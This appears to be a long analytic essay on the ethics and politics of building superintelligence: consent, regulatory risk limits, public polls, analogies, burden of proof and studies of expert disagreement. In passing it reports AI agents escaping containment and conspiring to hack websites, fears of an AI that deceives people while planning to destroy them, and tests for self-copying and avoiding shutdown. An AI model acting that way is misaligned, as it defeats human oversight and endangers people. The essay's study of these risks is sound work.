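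No institution can collect the world's consent. Most of the leading companies are American, so voters in a country with about 4% of the world's people have more influence over them than anyone else does, and in the November 2026 midterms those voters were choosing between candidates on many issues at once. A majority also can't consent for everybody, just as two of the three passengers can't consent for the third by voting to jump the bridge.

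Democracies sometimes impose deadly risks on people who voted against them, most obviously through conscription. Häggström's proposal is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it isn't a full substitute for each person's consent. A well-informed majority might also vote to go ahead, against his wishes.

### Does delay impose deaths too?

Optimists reply that nobody consented to dying of old age either. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If a government delays a cure, the people who die waiting for it never agreed to the delay.

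This reply works only if withholding a benefit is morally similar to imposing a risk, and many philosophers think it isn't. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must let the five die. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI killed everyone would have done something worse than a government that let people keep dying of diseases it hadn't caused.

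But a ban stops other people from helping, and blocking an ambulance is worse than not calling one. Optimists can fairly say that a government that forbids superintelligence is more like the person blocking the ambulance, and that it owes the sick a justification.

Building superintelligence to save lives might kill everyone. When a dying patient asks for an untested drug, there is a strong case for allowing it, since the patient is the one who will suffer if it fails. But superintelligence can't be tested only on volunteers, so people who want to take the gamble can't do so without making everyone else take it too.

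Even people who reject the distinction between killing and letting die, and only count deaths, should accept some delay. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lose at most that many lives, even if a successful launch would have saved everyone. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If a year of safety work cut a 20% risk by a tenth, the risk would fall by 2 points, well above that threshold.

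Someone who thinks imposing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one would wait a year to lower the risk from superintelligent AI by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This distinction matters most when the risk is already low or safety work is slow.

### What regulators accept

Governments already decide how much risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. These are some of their official limits:

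| Official document | Risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) | Death of a worker from a hazardous activity | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Same | Death of a member of the public from that activity | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Same | One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, safety goals (1986) | Prompt death of an average person living near a reactor, from an accident there | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
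| US Federal Aviation Administration, guidance on aircraft systems | Each kind of system failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner | About 1 in a billion per hour of flight |

The British limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Workers choose a dangerous job and get paid for it, while the public has the risk imposed on it, so consent already affects how much risk British regulators allow.

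A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.1% over a decade. Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction from AI over the same period at more than 10%, which is at least 100 times that limit. Even Aaronson's 2%, if it covered a decade, would be 20 times the limit.

These comparisons also treat each death separately. The British rule for large accidents allows an average of one death per century from accidents that kill exactly 50 people. Applying the same average to an accident that killed 8 billion would set the limit at about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody wrote the rule with extinction in mind, and nobody could show that any human activity meets such a limit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers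 still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

Optimists have a better objection to the comparison, which is that a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most people, while a power station makes little difference to how long people live. Regulators do take alternatives into account. Under the American nuclear goals, the danger from reactors should also be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and the British framework allows exceptions to its limits for exceptional reasons. Drug regulators accept much more dangerous side effects in a cancer drug than in a headache pill. But a company asking for such an exception has to produce evidence of the benefit, and so far there are only forecasts that superintelligence would cure ageing.

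Regulators also have much better evidence about aircraft. The billion-to-one figure started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, and engineers divided that tenth among an assumed 100 possible failures. No such record exists for superintelligence, so a company could not currently show that it met any of these limits, even if it did.

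### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public consent is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

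The unusually mixed group of first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

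Under the second condition, proof of safety would not be enough, because a public that understood the technology could still refuse it. But the statement doesn't say what counts as strong support, how to measure it or which countries' people would have to give it.

The institute released a poll with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that his organisation had asked and that people found it unacceptable, though the poll covered only 2,000 adults in the United States.

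### What the public says

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of that poll. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, then chose how it should be developed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said it should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe.

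Other polls from 2025 and 2026 used different questions about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey, which is one of the more reliable because it drew its respondents from a panel built by random sampling. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a newer Bryson Gillette survey about superintelligence itself. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* report questions that contrast speed or innovation with caution.

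| Reported by | When, and who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 2025, Americans | Should companies create AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or only once shown to be safe, 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
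| Rutgers | August 2026, Americans | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Labow | 24 to 28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, about 25% at the right pace, 8% too slowly |
| Mousicos | End of September 2026, 1,000 registered US voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |

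The questions are summarized. Pollsters using different wording a year apart all found that most Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. The majority crosses party lines, although in the AP-NORC poll 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

Fewer people support stopping altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Only 30% in the 2025 survey would never allow superhuman AI. The 58% who oppose companies building superintelligence probably include people who would accept it later, or from someone other than a company.

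Not everyone who dislikes the present course rejects the goal. In the 2025 survey, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. About two-thirds called possible extinction a good reason not to develop it, as did 79% of those who knew most about what current AI can do.

The same survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked above the companies. Semafor reports a Gallup survey with Bentley University in which only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either the Democrats or the Republicans. Widespread distrust of both businesses and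 political parties makes democratic consent harder to obtain.

Less is known about other countries. PauseAI, a campaign group, lists a YouGov poll in which more than 60% of Britons supported a treaty banning superintelligence, and a Sentience Institute survey in which 62.9% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The figures are close, but the questions were different.

Attitudes to AI in general vary much more. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Those answers concern everyday AI, and online samples in poorer countries tend to overrepresent city dwellers and the well educated. Still, the differences are a reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American opinion.

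### What the polls cannot show

Small changes in wording can substantially change poll results. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how it was described. When the pollsters asked people to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping control of AI, at least 82% agreed with each. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and few would say they oppose an off switch.

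Campaigners can also overstate survey results. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development in the institute's own survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But in the same survey, 16% would let superhuman AI go ahead through normal business or as quickly as possible, and another 16% had mixed views. The 64% is a much fairer summary, though respondents first read that superhuman AI might follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts, which may have raised even that figure.

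Survey results depend just as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a discussion at Harvard. Before the discussion, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. People who choose to attend such a discussion or sign open letters on the subject are not typical.

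Most of the 2026 polls about AI's dangers also date from September, just after heavy news coverage of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Some of that alarm may fade, but Americans were already uneasy in June, when Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned, almost the same as a year earlier.

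None of these pollsters asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits, which Aaronson calls a person's Faust parameter. Someone whose limit was one in a million and someone whose limit was one in five could both call extinction a good reason not to build superintelligence and an end to disease a good reason to build it. Häggström's belief that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for a thousand-year life is a guess.

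A pollster could offer different groups the same benefits at risks of 0.01%, 1% and 10%, and see which risks a majority would accept. The answers would need careful interpretation, because people often respond to a risk of 1 in 1,000 much as they do to 1 in 100,000. They would also depend on whether respondents believed in the cures and whether they thought waiting a few years would reduce the risk.

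## How do comparisons, labels and the burden of proof shape the argument?

Pollsters can change people's answers about AI by changing the question, and people on both sides of the debate do much the same with the comparisons they choose. Comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette nearly rules out building it, because nobody has a good reason to play. If the comparison is instead to surgery for a fatal illness, refusing looks like the dangerous choice.

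### Roulette or surgery

The computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell have both compared AI development to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has about a 17% chance of dying. Survivors usually gain nothing worth having, and a player who puts the gun down is safe. The comparison therefore fits AI only if people would be fairly safe without superintelligence and would gain little from it.

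Bostrom objects that people who go without superintelligence aren't safe, since they will all die of something else. He compares the choice to one facing a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but also a chance of many healthy years.

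Most people alive today are in a much less urgent position than that patient. Someone with six months to live who could gain ten years from an operation would live longer on average by accepting any risk of death up to 95%. Someone with 40 years left would have to gain at least 760 more years to justify a 95% risk in the same way, far more than any heart operation offers.

The surgery comparison also fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Every person alive will die, but humanity could continue for a very long time without superintelligence, so someone who takes the impersonal view may find roulette the closer match. A heart surgeon can also tell a patient how many earlier patients survived, but superintelligence has no such record because nobody has built it yet. Bostrom says that the patient's choice depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available,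 so a critic could accept his whole comparison and still ask to wait.

Amodei objects to the phrase "grim cosmic dice" because it implies fixed odds, and the same objection applies to Russian roulette. He thinks the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He is right that these things matter, but if people can improve the odds, that is also a reason to wait, just as a roulette player who could take the bullet out should do so before pulling the trigger. And dice are a fair description for most people, because they have no say in how a company trains its models.

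*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, compares superintelligence to the arrival of farming. It argues that farming would have felt like the end of the world to a tribe of hunter-gatherers, and in an important sense it was, because it destroyed their way of life. Anyone who accepts this comparison will see superintelligence as one more upheaval, but people survived the arrival of farming, and extinction would leave nobody to adapt. The comparison works best for someone who would see AI systems as succeeding humanity the way farmers succeeded hunter-gatherers.

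### The Trinity test

Some physicists worried that the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat of the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues calculated that the burning gas would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it, so the fire would go out.

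They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". But their report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so we can't tell from this caution exactly how sure they were on the day.

Häggström finds the wording of OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 eerily similar to that of the report by Konopinski's team. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. But the grounds for confidence were very different. Konopinski's team could calculate from a well-tested theory of nuclear physics, while OpenAI had no comparable theory of how GPT-4 would behave. GPT-4 was safe mainly because it was weak, and that reason disappears as models improve.

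The test's harmless outcome is little evidence of whether going ahead was reasonable. The atmosphere could not have caught fire, whether or not anyone had checked. If it had, nobody would have survived to call the decision a mistake. The Manhattan Project also shows how a race can continue after its original purpose has gone. The United States began the project because it feared Germany would build a bomb first, but work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before Trinity.

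### Who has to prove what?

Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Andreessen puts the burden on the critics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his investment firm, a16z, he calls their position "non-scientific" and asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would prove it false, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. He complains that the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

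The burden of proof can decide the dispute when the evidence is weak. Suppose researchers can say only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, and everyone agrees to stop if it is above Aaronson's 2%. Neither side can prove its case, so development stops if developers have to prove that the risk is below 2%, and continues if critics have to prove that it is above 2%. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten called this kind of argument "null hypothesis football", because each side keeps kicking the burden back to the other.

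Courts make prosecutors prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Regulators make drug companies prove that a drug is safe because the companies know most about it and stand to profit. Both reasons favour putting most of the burden of proof on AI developers, since extinction is irreversible and developers know far more about their models than anyone else. That doesn't mean they should have to prove that the risk is zero, which nobody could do. Optimists can also fairly ask critics to show that a delay would reduce the risk enough to justify what people lose by waiting.

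Amodei places the burden of proof differently from Häggström. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A company that is unsure would keep going under Amodei's rule but wait under Häggström's.

Andreessen's questions deserve an answer. Without building a superintelligence, nobody can directly test the claim that it would kill everyone, but people can test predictions about weaker systems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted certain events as warning signs, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. All of this had happened by September 2026. This doesn't show that extinction will follow, but people who named these events as reasons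 to worry should now be more worried.

Andreessen also makes large claims that nobody can test in advance. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and is certain that an AI can't want anything because it isn't alive. If a forecast of disaster needs a testable hypothesis before anyone acts on it, so does his forecast about China.

### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict where AI will lead, and that people should therefore "take the plunge". He compares AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw the scientific revolution, the religious wars, or the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks almost anyone replaying history would keep the press. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific forecast, including extinction, as unlikely. He also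 thinks that arguing about AI makes people too gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than to imagine how a complicated world would hold together.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. He considers three arguments that Cowen might have had in mind:

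- **Inventions have never killed everyone.** Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander says that about a dozen human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, which then wiped out its predecessor. That suggests a risk near 100%. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other, and in his view Cowen hasn't.
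- **Extinction is one possibility among many.** If there are a hundred ways things could go, each might seem to have a 1% chance. But a person could make any outcome look unlikely by inventing more alternatives to it.
- **There is no proof of danger.** Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and it could.

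Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and asked Cowen for a number. He is right that ignorance alone can't make a disaster unlikely. In the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, another reply to Cowen's essay, a commenter adds that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That argument counts against Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster as well as Cowen's calm.

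Alexander is wrong that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether humanity will go extinct, survive without power, or flourish. If they give each outcome 50%, the probabilities add up to 150%. The probabilities depend on how the person divides up the possibilities, which is the same flaw Alexander finds in the second argument.

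He also doesn't answer the best part of Cowen's essay. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. Cowen replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. For decades, Americans have lived with little radical technological change and under the protection of their country's power, and he expects both conditions to end whatever they decide about AI. In his view, the choice is then between uncertain futures, and AI might at least help with other dangers. Cowen is right to weigh going ahead against a realistic alternative, as Bostrom does with the heart patient.

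But this argument needs more knowledge than radical agnosticism allows. Cowen thinks the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that waiting could produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and that international cooperation won't happen. If he can make these forecasts, so can his critics, and the evidence for each side's forecasts has to be weighed. The printing press is also a biased example, because people can look back only on inventions that humanity survived.

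In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, from May 2023, Cowen says critics need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state. By September 2026 he was challenging them to make predictions that people could invest in. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) replies that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well.

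Markets can't easily settle the question, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. People who expected extinction might save less, which would push up interest rates, but people who expected to become rich soon would also save less. A rise in rates might therefore show that investors expected a dramatic change, but not whether they expected extinction or wealth.

### Doomers, accelerationists and the orthodox

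A person could be both a "doomer" and an "accelerationist", because the first label describes a forecast and the second a policy. Someone might think a catastrophe likely and still want to go faster. Plenty of people are neither. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he rejects the idea that humanity might be gone within five years. He thinks the constant talk of extinction has made things worse.

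The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" are especially misleading for people who build AI and also warn about it. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the July statement on pacing. Each of them might be called a doomer based only on the signature, or an accelerationist based only on the job.

Andreessen fits the accelerationist label better than most, but even he doesn't expect change to be especially fast. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace, because eight billion people make the world messy. His impatience may come partly from expecting a lot of friction, which someone who knew only the label would miss.

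The label "Orthodox" comes from *Reform AI Alignment*, a half-joking blog post from November 2022 in which Aaronson named two groups of people worried about AI after branches of Judaism. The Orthodox, led by Yudkowsky, feared an AI that would deceive people while planning to destroy them, and saw little value in studying the weak systems of the time. Aaronson's own Reform group worried at least as much about people using AI as a weapon, and thought research on existing systems was one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas worked.

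Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, replied in the comments that four of Aaronson's eight contrasts were unfair to the Orthodox. For instance, Aaronson had written that they mainly feared an AI that turned from harmless to murderous within hours or days, but Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months. Another commenter thought the eight contrasts divided people within the existing groups instead of separating the groups from each other, since many people who worry about a misaligned superintelligence don't think humanity is doomed.

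The religious vocabulary also makes the whole subject easier to dismiss. Andreessen calls concern about AI risk a cult and compares it to older movements that expected the end of the world. In his September 2026 post, Aaronson agrees that the concern sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky seems like a prophet. But he says nobody has to take it on faith any more, because the evidence is now front-page news. He now thinks Yudkowsky was right about what civilisation's greatest challenge would be. The label "orthodox" covers both this belief and the much stronger one that everyone will die.

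### When do motives matter?

When Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", he was making an argument that Andreessen had set out in 2023. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted a ban because they could make money selling it illegally. Andreessen says that AI regulation has both kinds of supporter and that the bootleggers usually win. As evidence, he says that the biggest American banks grew much larger after the 2010 financial reforms. If he is right, that is a reason to look hard at who would benefit from a proposed rule, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, since alcohol was harmful even though bootleggers profited from the ban.

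Andreessen admits that questioning people's motives is not enough, but he still writes that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". His own firm invests in AI, and CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* describes him as a member of the President's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs. Discounting everyone with something to gain would leave very few people who know much about AI.

Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, has similar suspicions but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Sacks fears that the government will do too much on behalf of the biggest companies, while Karpf fears that it will do too little and let them regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei believes what he says, but that his September proposals all benefited Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He compares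 Anthropic's outside evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and expects poorly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

Amodei's November outline would address part of this by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to work for Anthropic.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, suspects self-deception more than lying. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he argues that evolution left people torn between their own interests and their group's, and that they protect themselves from the conflict with flattering stories about why they act. He finds sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up" with self-interest in the calls for a slowdown. This may well be true of Amodei, but Goertzel says it is true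 of everyone, including himself, so it doesn't help decide who is right about AI.

Critics have their own version of the charge. Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing, complains in *Oppenheimer, Inc.* (2026) that a few companies collect enormous gains while the public bears the risk. People who gain this way have a reason to believe the risk is acceptable. Companies can become too hopeful even if nobody deceives themselves, because employees who decide the danger is too great tend to leave, as Coxon did, and the more hopeful ones stay.

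Profit can also give a company reason to play up the danger. A warning can make its product sound powerful and bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, but it can also frighten customers and lead to a ban. An outsider can therefore find a selfish motive for almost anything an AI company says. In *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All within 6 Months*, the blogger Prediction Market Prof (2026) first declares the labs' warnings "bullshit" and then guesses that the labs made them because they were preparing to cut spending. This gets the order wrong, because other evidence has to show that a claim is false before a hidden motive can explain the falsehood.

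A speaker's motive matters if it would lead them to make the same claim whether or not the claim was true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company that built it would issue a warning 90% of the time if it was dangerous and 30% of the time if it wasn't. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If the company would profit so much from a warning that it would issue one 90% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. It shouldn't fall below that, because proof of a selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence without showing that the model is safe.

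Motives matter much less when outsiders can check the argument. Anyone can work through a model of an AI race without trusting the person who built it. Trust matters more for METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is accelerating, because the company redacted most of the best evidence. Motives are also less of a concern when speakers stand to lose by what they say. Hubinger has little obvious reason to invent the claim that his own employer has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

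Marcus reports that people spread lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon's career and honesty matter to his account of what colleagues believe in private, since outsiders can't hear those conversations, and Marcus thinks Coxon's work at the labs put him in a position to know. They matter far less to his forecast that AI could soon kill everyone, because neither his colleagues' sincerity nor his own politics would settle whether it is right.

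## Do the two sides disagree about values or about what will happen?

Someone who calls superintelligence too dangerous might see a high probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction, might be willing to accept only a small risk of one, or both. The probability is a forecast, but how much risk a person will accept depends partly on their values.

Imagine four people who expect the same benefits from superintelligence and the same future without it:

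| | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest chance they would accept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 1% | Stop |
| Ben | 5% | 10% | Go ahead |
| Carla | 0.1% | 2% | Go ahead |
| Dev | 20% | 2% | Stop |

Ana and Ben agree about how likely a catastrophe is but differ in their values or their tolerance for risk, so better forecasts wouldn't settle their dispute. Carla and Dev would take exactly the same risks, so if new evidence persuaded both of them that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, or that it was 20%, they would agree about what to do.

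It matters that all four expect the same benefits, because a threshold depends on forecasts as well as values. Suppose Ben would accept a 10% risk only because he expects superintelligence to cure ageing. If he stopped believing in the cure, his threshold might fall to Ana's 1% without any change in his values. Aaronson's 2% threshold likewise depended partly on his pessimism about a future without AI.

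### Eight years of podcast arguments

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), business-school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied how people defend their views on AI risk. They used transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast's guests include many leading AI researchers and executives, and the interviews usually last two to three hours.

Language models did most of the reading. They summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any unstated premises the argument needed. DeepSeek and Claude did each step separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later step, in which the models decided where two arguments conflicted.

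The podcast guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, then used the models to judge whether one person could consistently hold both. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. The researchers then used the models to look for the premises on which each inconsistent pair conflicted. A conflict counted as a "root" if it would remain even after the two speakers had settled their other disagreements.

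| Kind of premise | What it claims | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing leads to another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was true | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Something is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4%. The expected share is the share each kind of premise would have had if opponents had disagreed about it in proportion to how often they used it. Facts made up well over a third of the premises but less than a fifth of the root disagreements, so opponents mostly accepted each other's facts. They disagreed much more than expected about what will happen and what causes what, and somewhat less than expected about values.

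All 7,526 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so they are weaker evidence than 7,526 independent pairs would be. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics, and each of the four differences is still unlikely to be due to chance.

They also grouped the arguments on each side by the story the speakers told. In the most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave living things, because people design it.

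#### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun thinks engineers can manage the catastrophic risks, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a hundred years or more without a single bug.

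The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- **A forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through systems that are first about as smart as a cat, which would give engineers time to add protections. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving and eventually modify itself.
- **A causal claim:** LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe.
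- **A factual claim:** LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy denies that this history tells us anything about a disaster no one can recover from.

The other four disagreements, including the one over jet engines and perpetual motion, would disappear if the two men agreed about whether AI will develop gradually. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the men do not disagree about values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The researchers call the three root disagreements "researchable questions". That seems right for the forecast, which people can check as each new generation of AI arrives. It is too hopeful for the other two, because nobody can safely test whether good AI systems can stop a rogue superintelligence.

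The same method can detect disputes over values. When guests discussed whether AI companions are good for people, 33.4% of their disagreements were about values, against an expected 25.6%. The researchers had far fewer arguments to compare on this subject, so the difference could be chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion-chatbot company, argued that AI reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thought contact with real people was better in itself, without disputing her measurements.

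### Forecasters who tried to agree

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

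They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group a median of 31. The main task was to find short-term questions, usually with an answer due by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Median estimate of that chance | At the start | At the end |
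|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even these small changes had little to do with the discussion, since many participants gave other reasons for them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The short-term questions explained very little of the disagreement either. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. AI's economic effects over the next few years, which people argue about constantly, also mattered little.

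Most of the gap came from beliefs about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they had different expectations about four things:

- how long it would take AI to get far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every last person would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
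- how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups disagreed most about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included harms short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, the groups gave similar risk estimates, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

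A difference of four centuries matters a great deal on the person-affecting view, because nobody alive today will see 2450. On the impersonal view, the difference matters much less in itself and the sceptics' 30% is alarming, although the later date still gives people far more time to prevent the harm.

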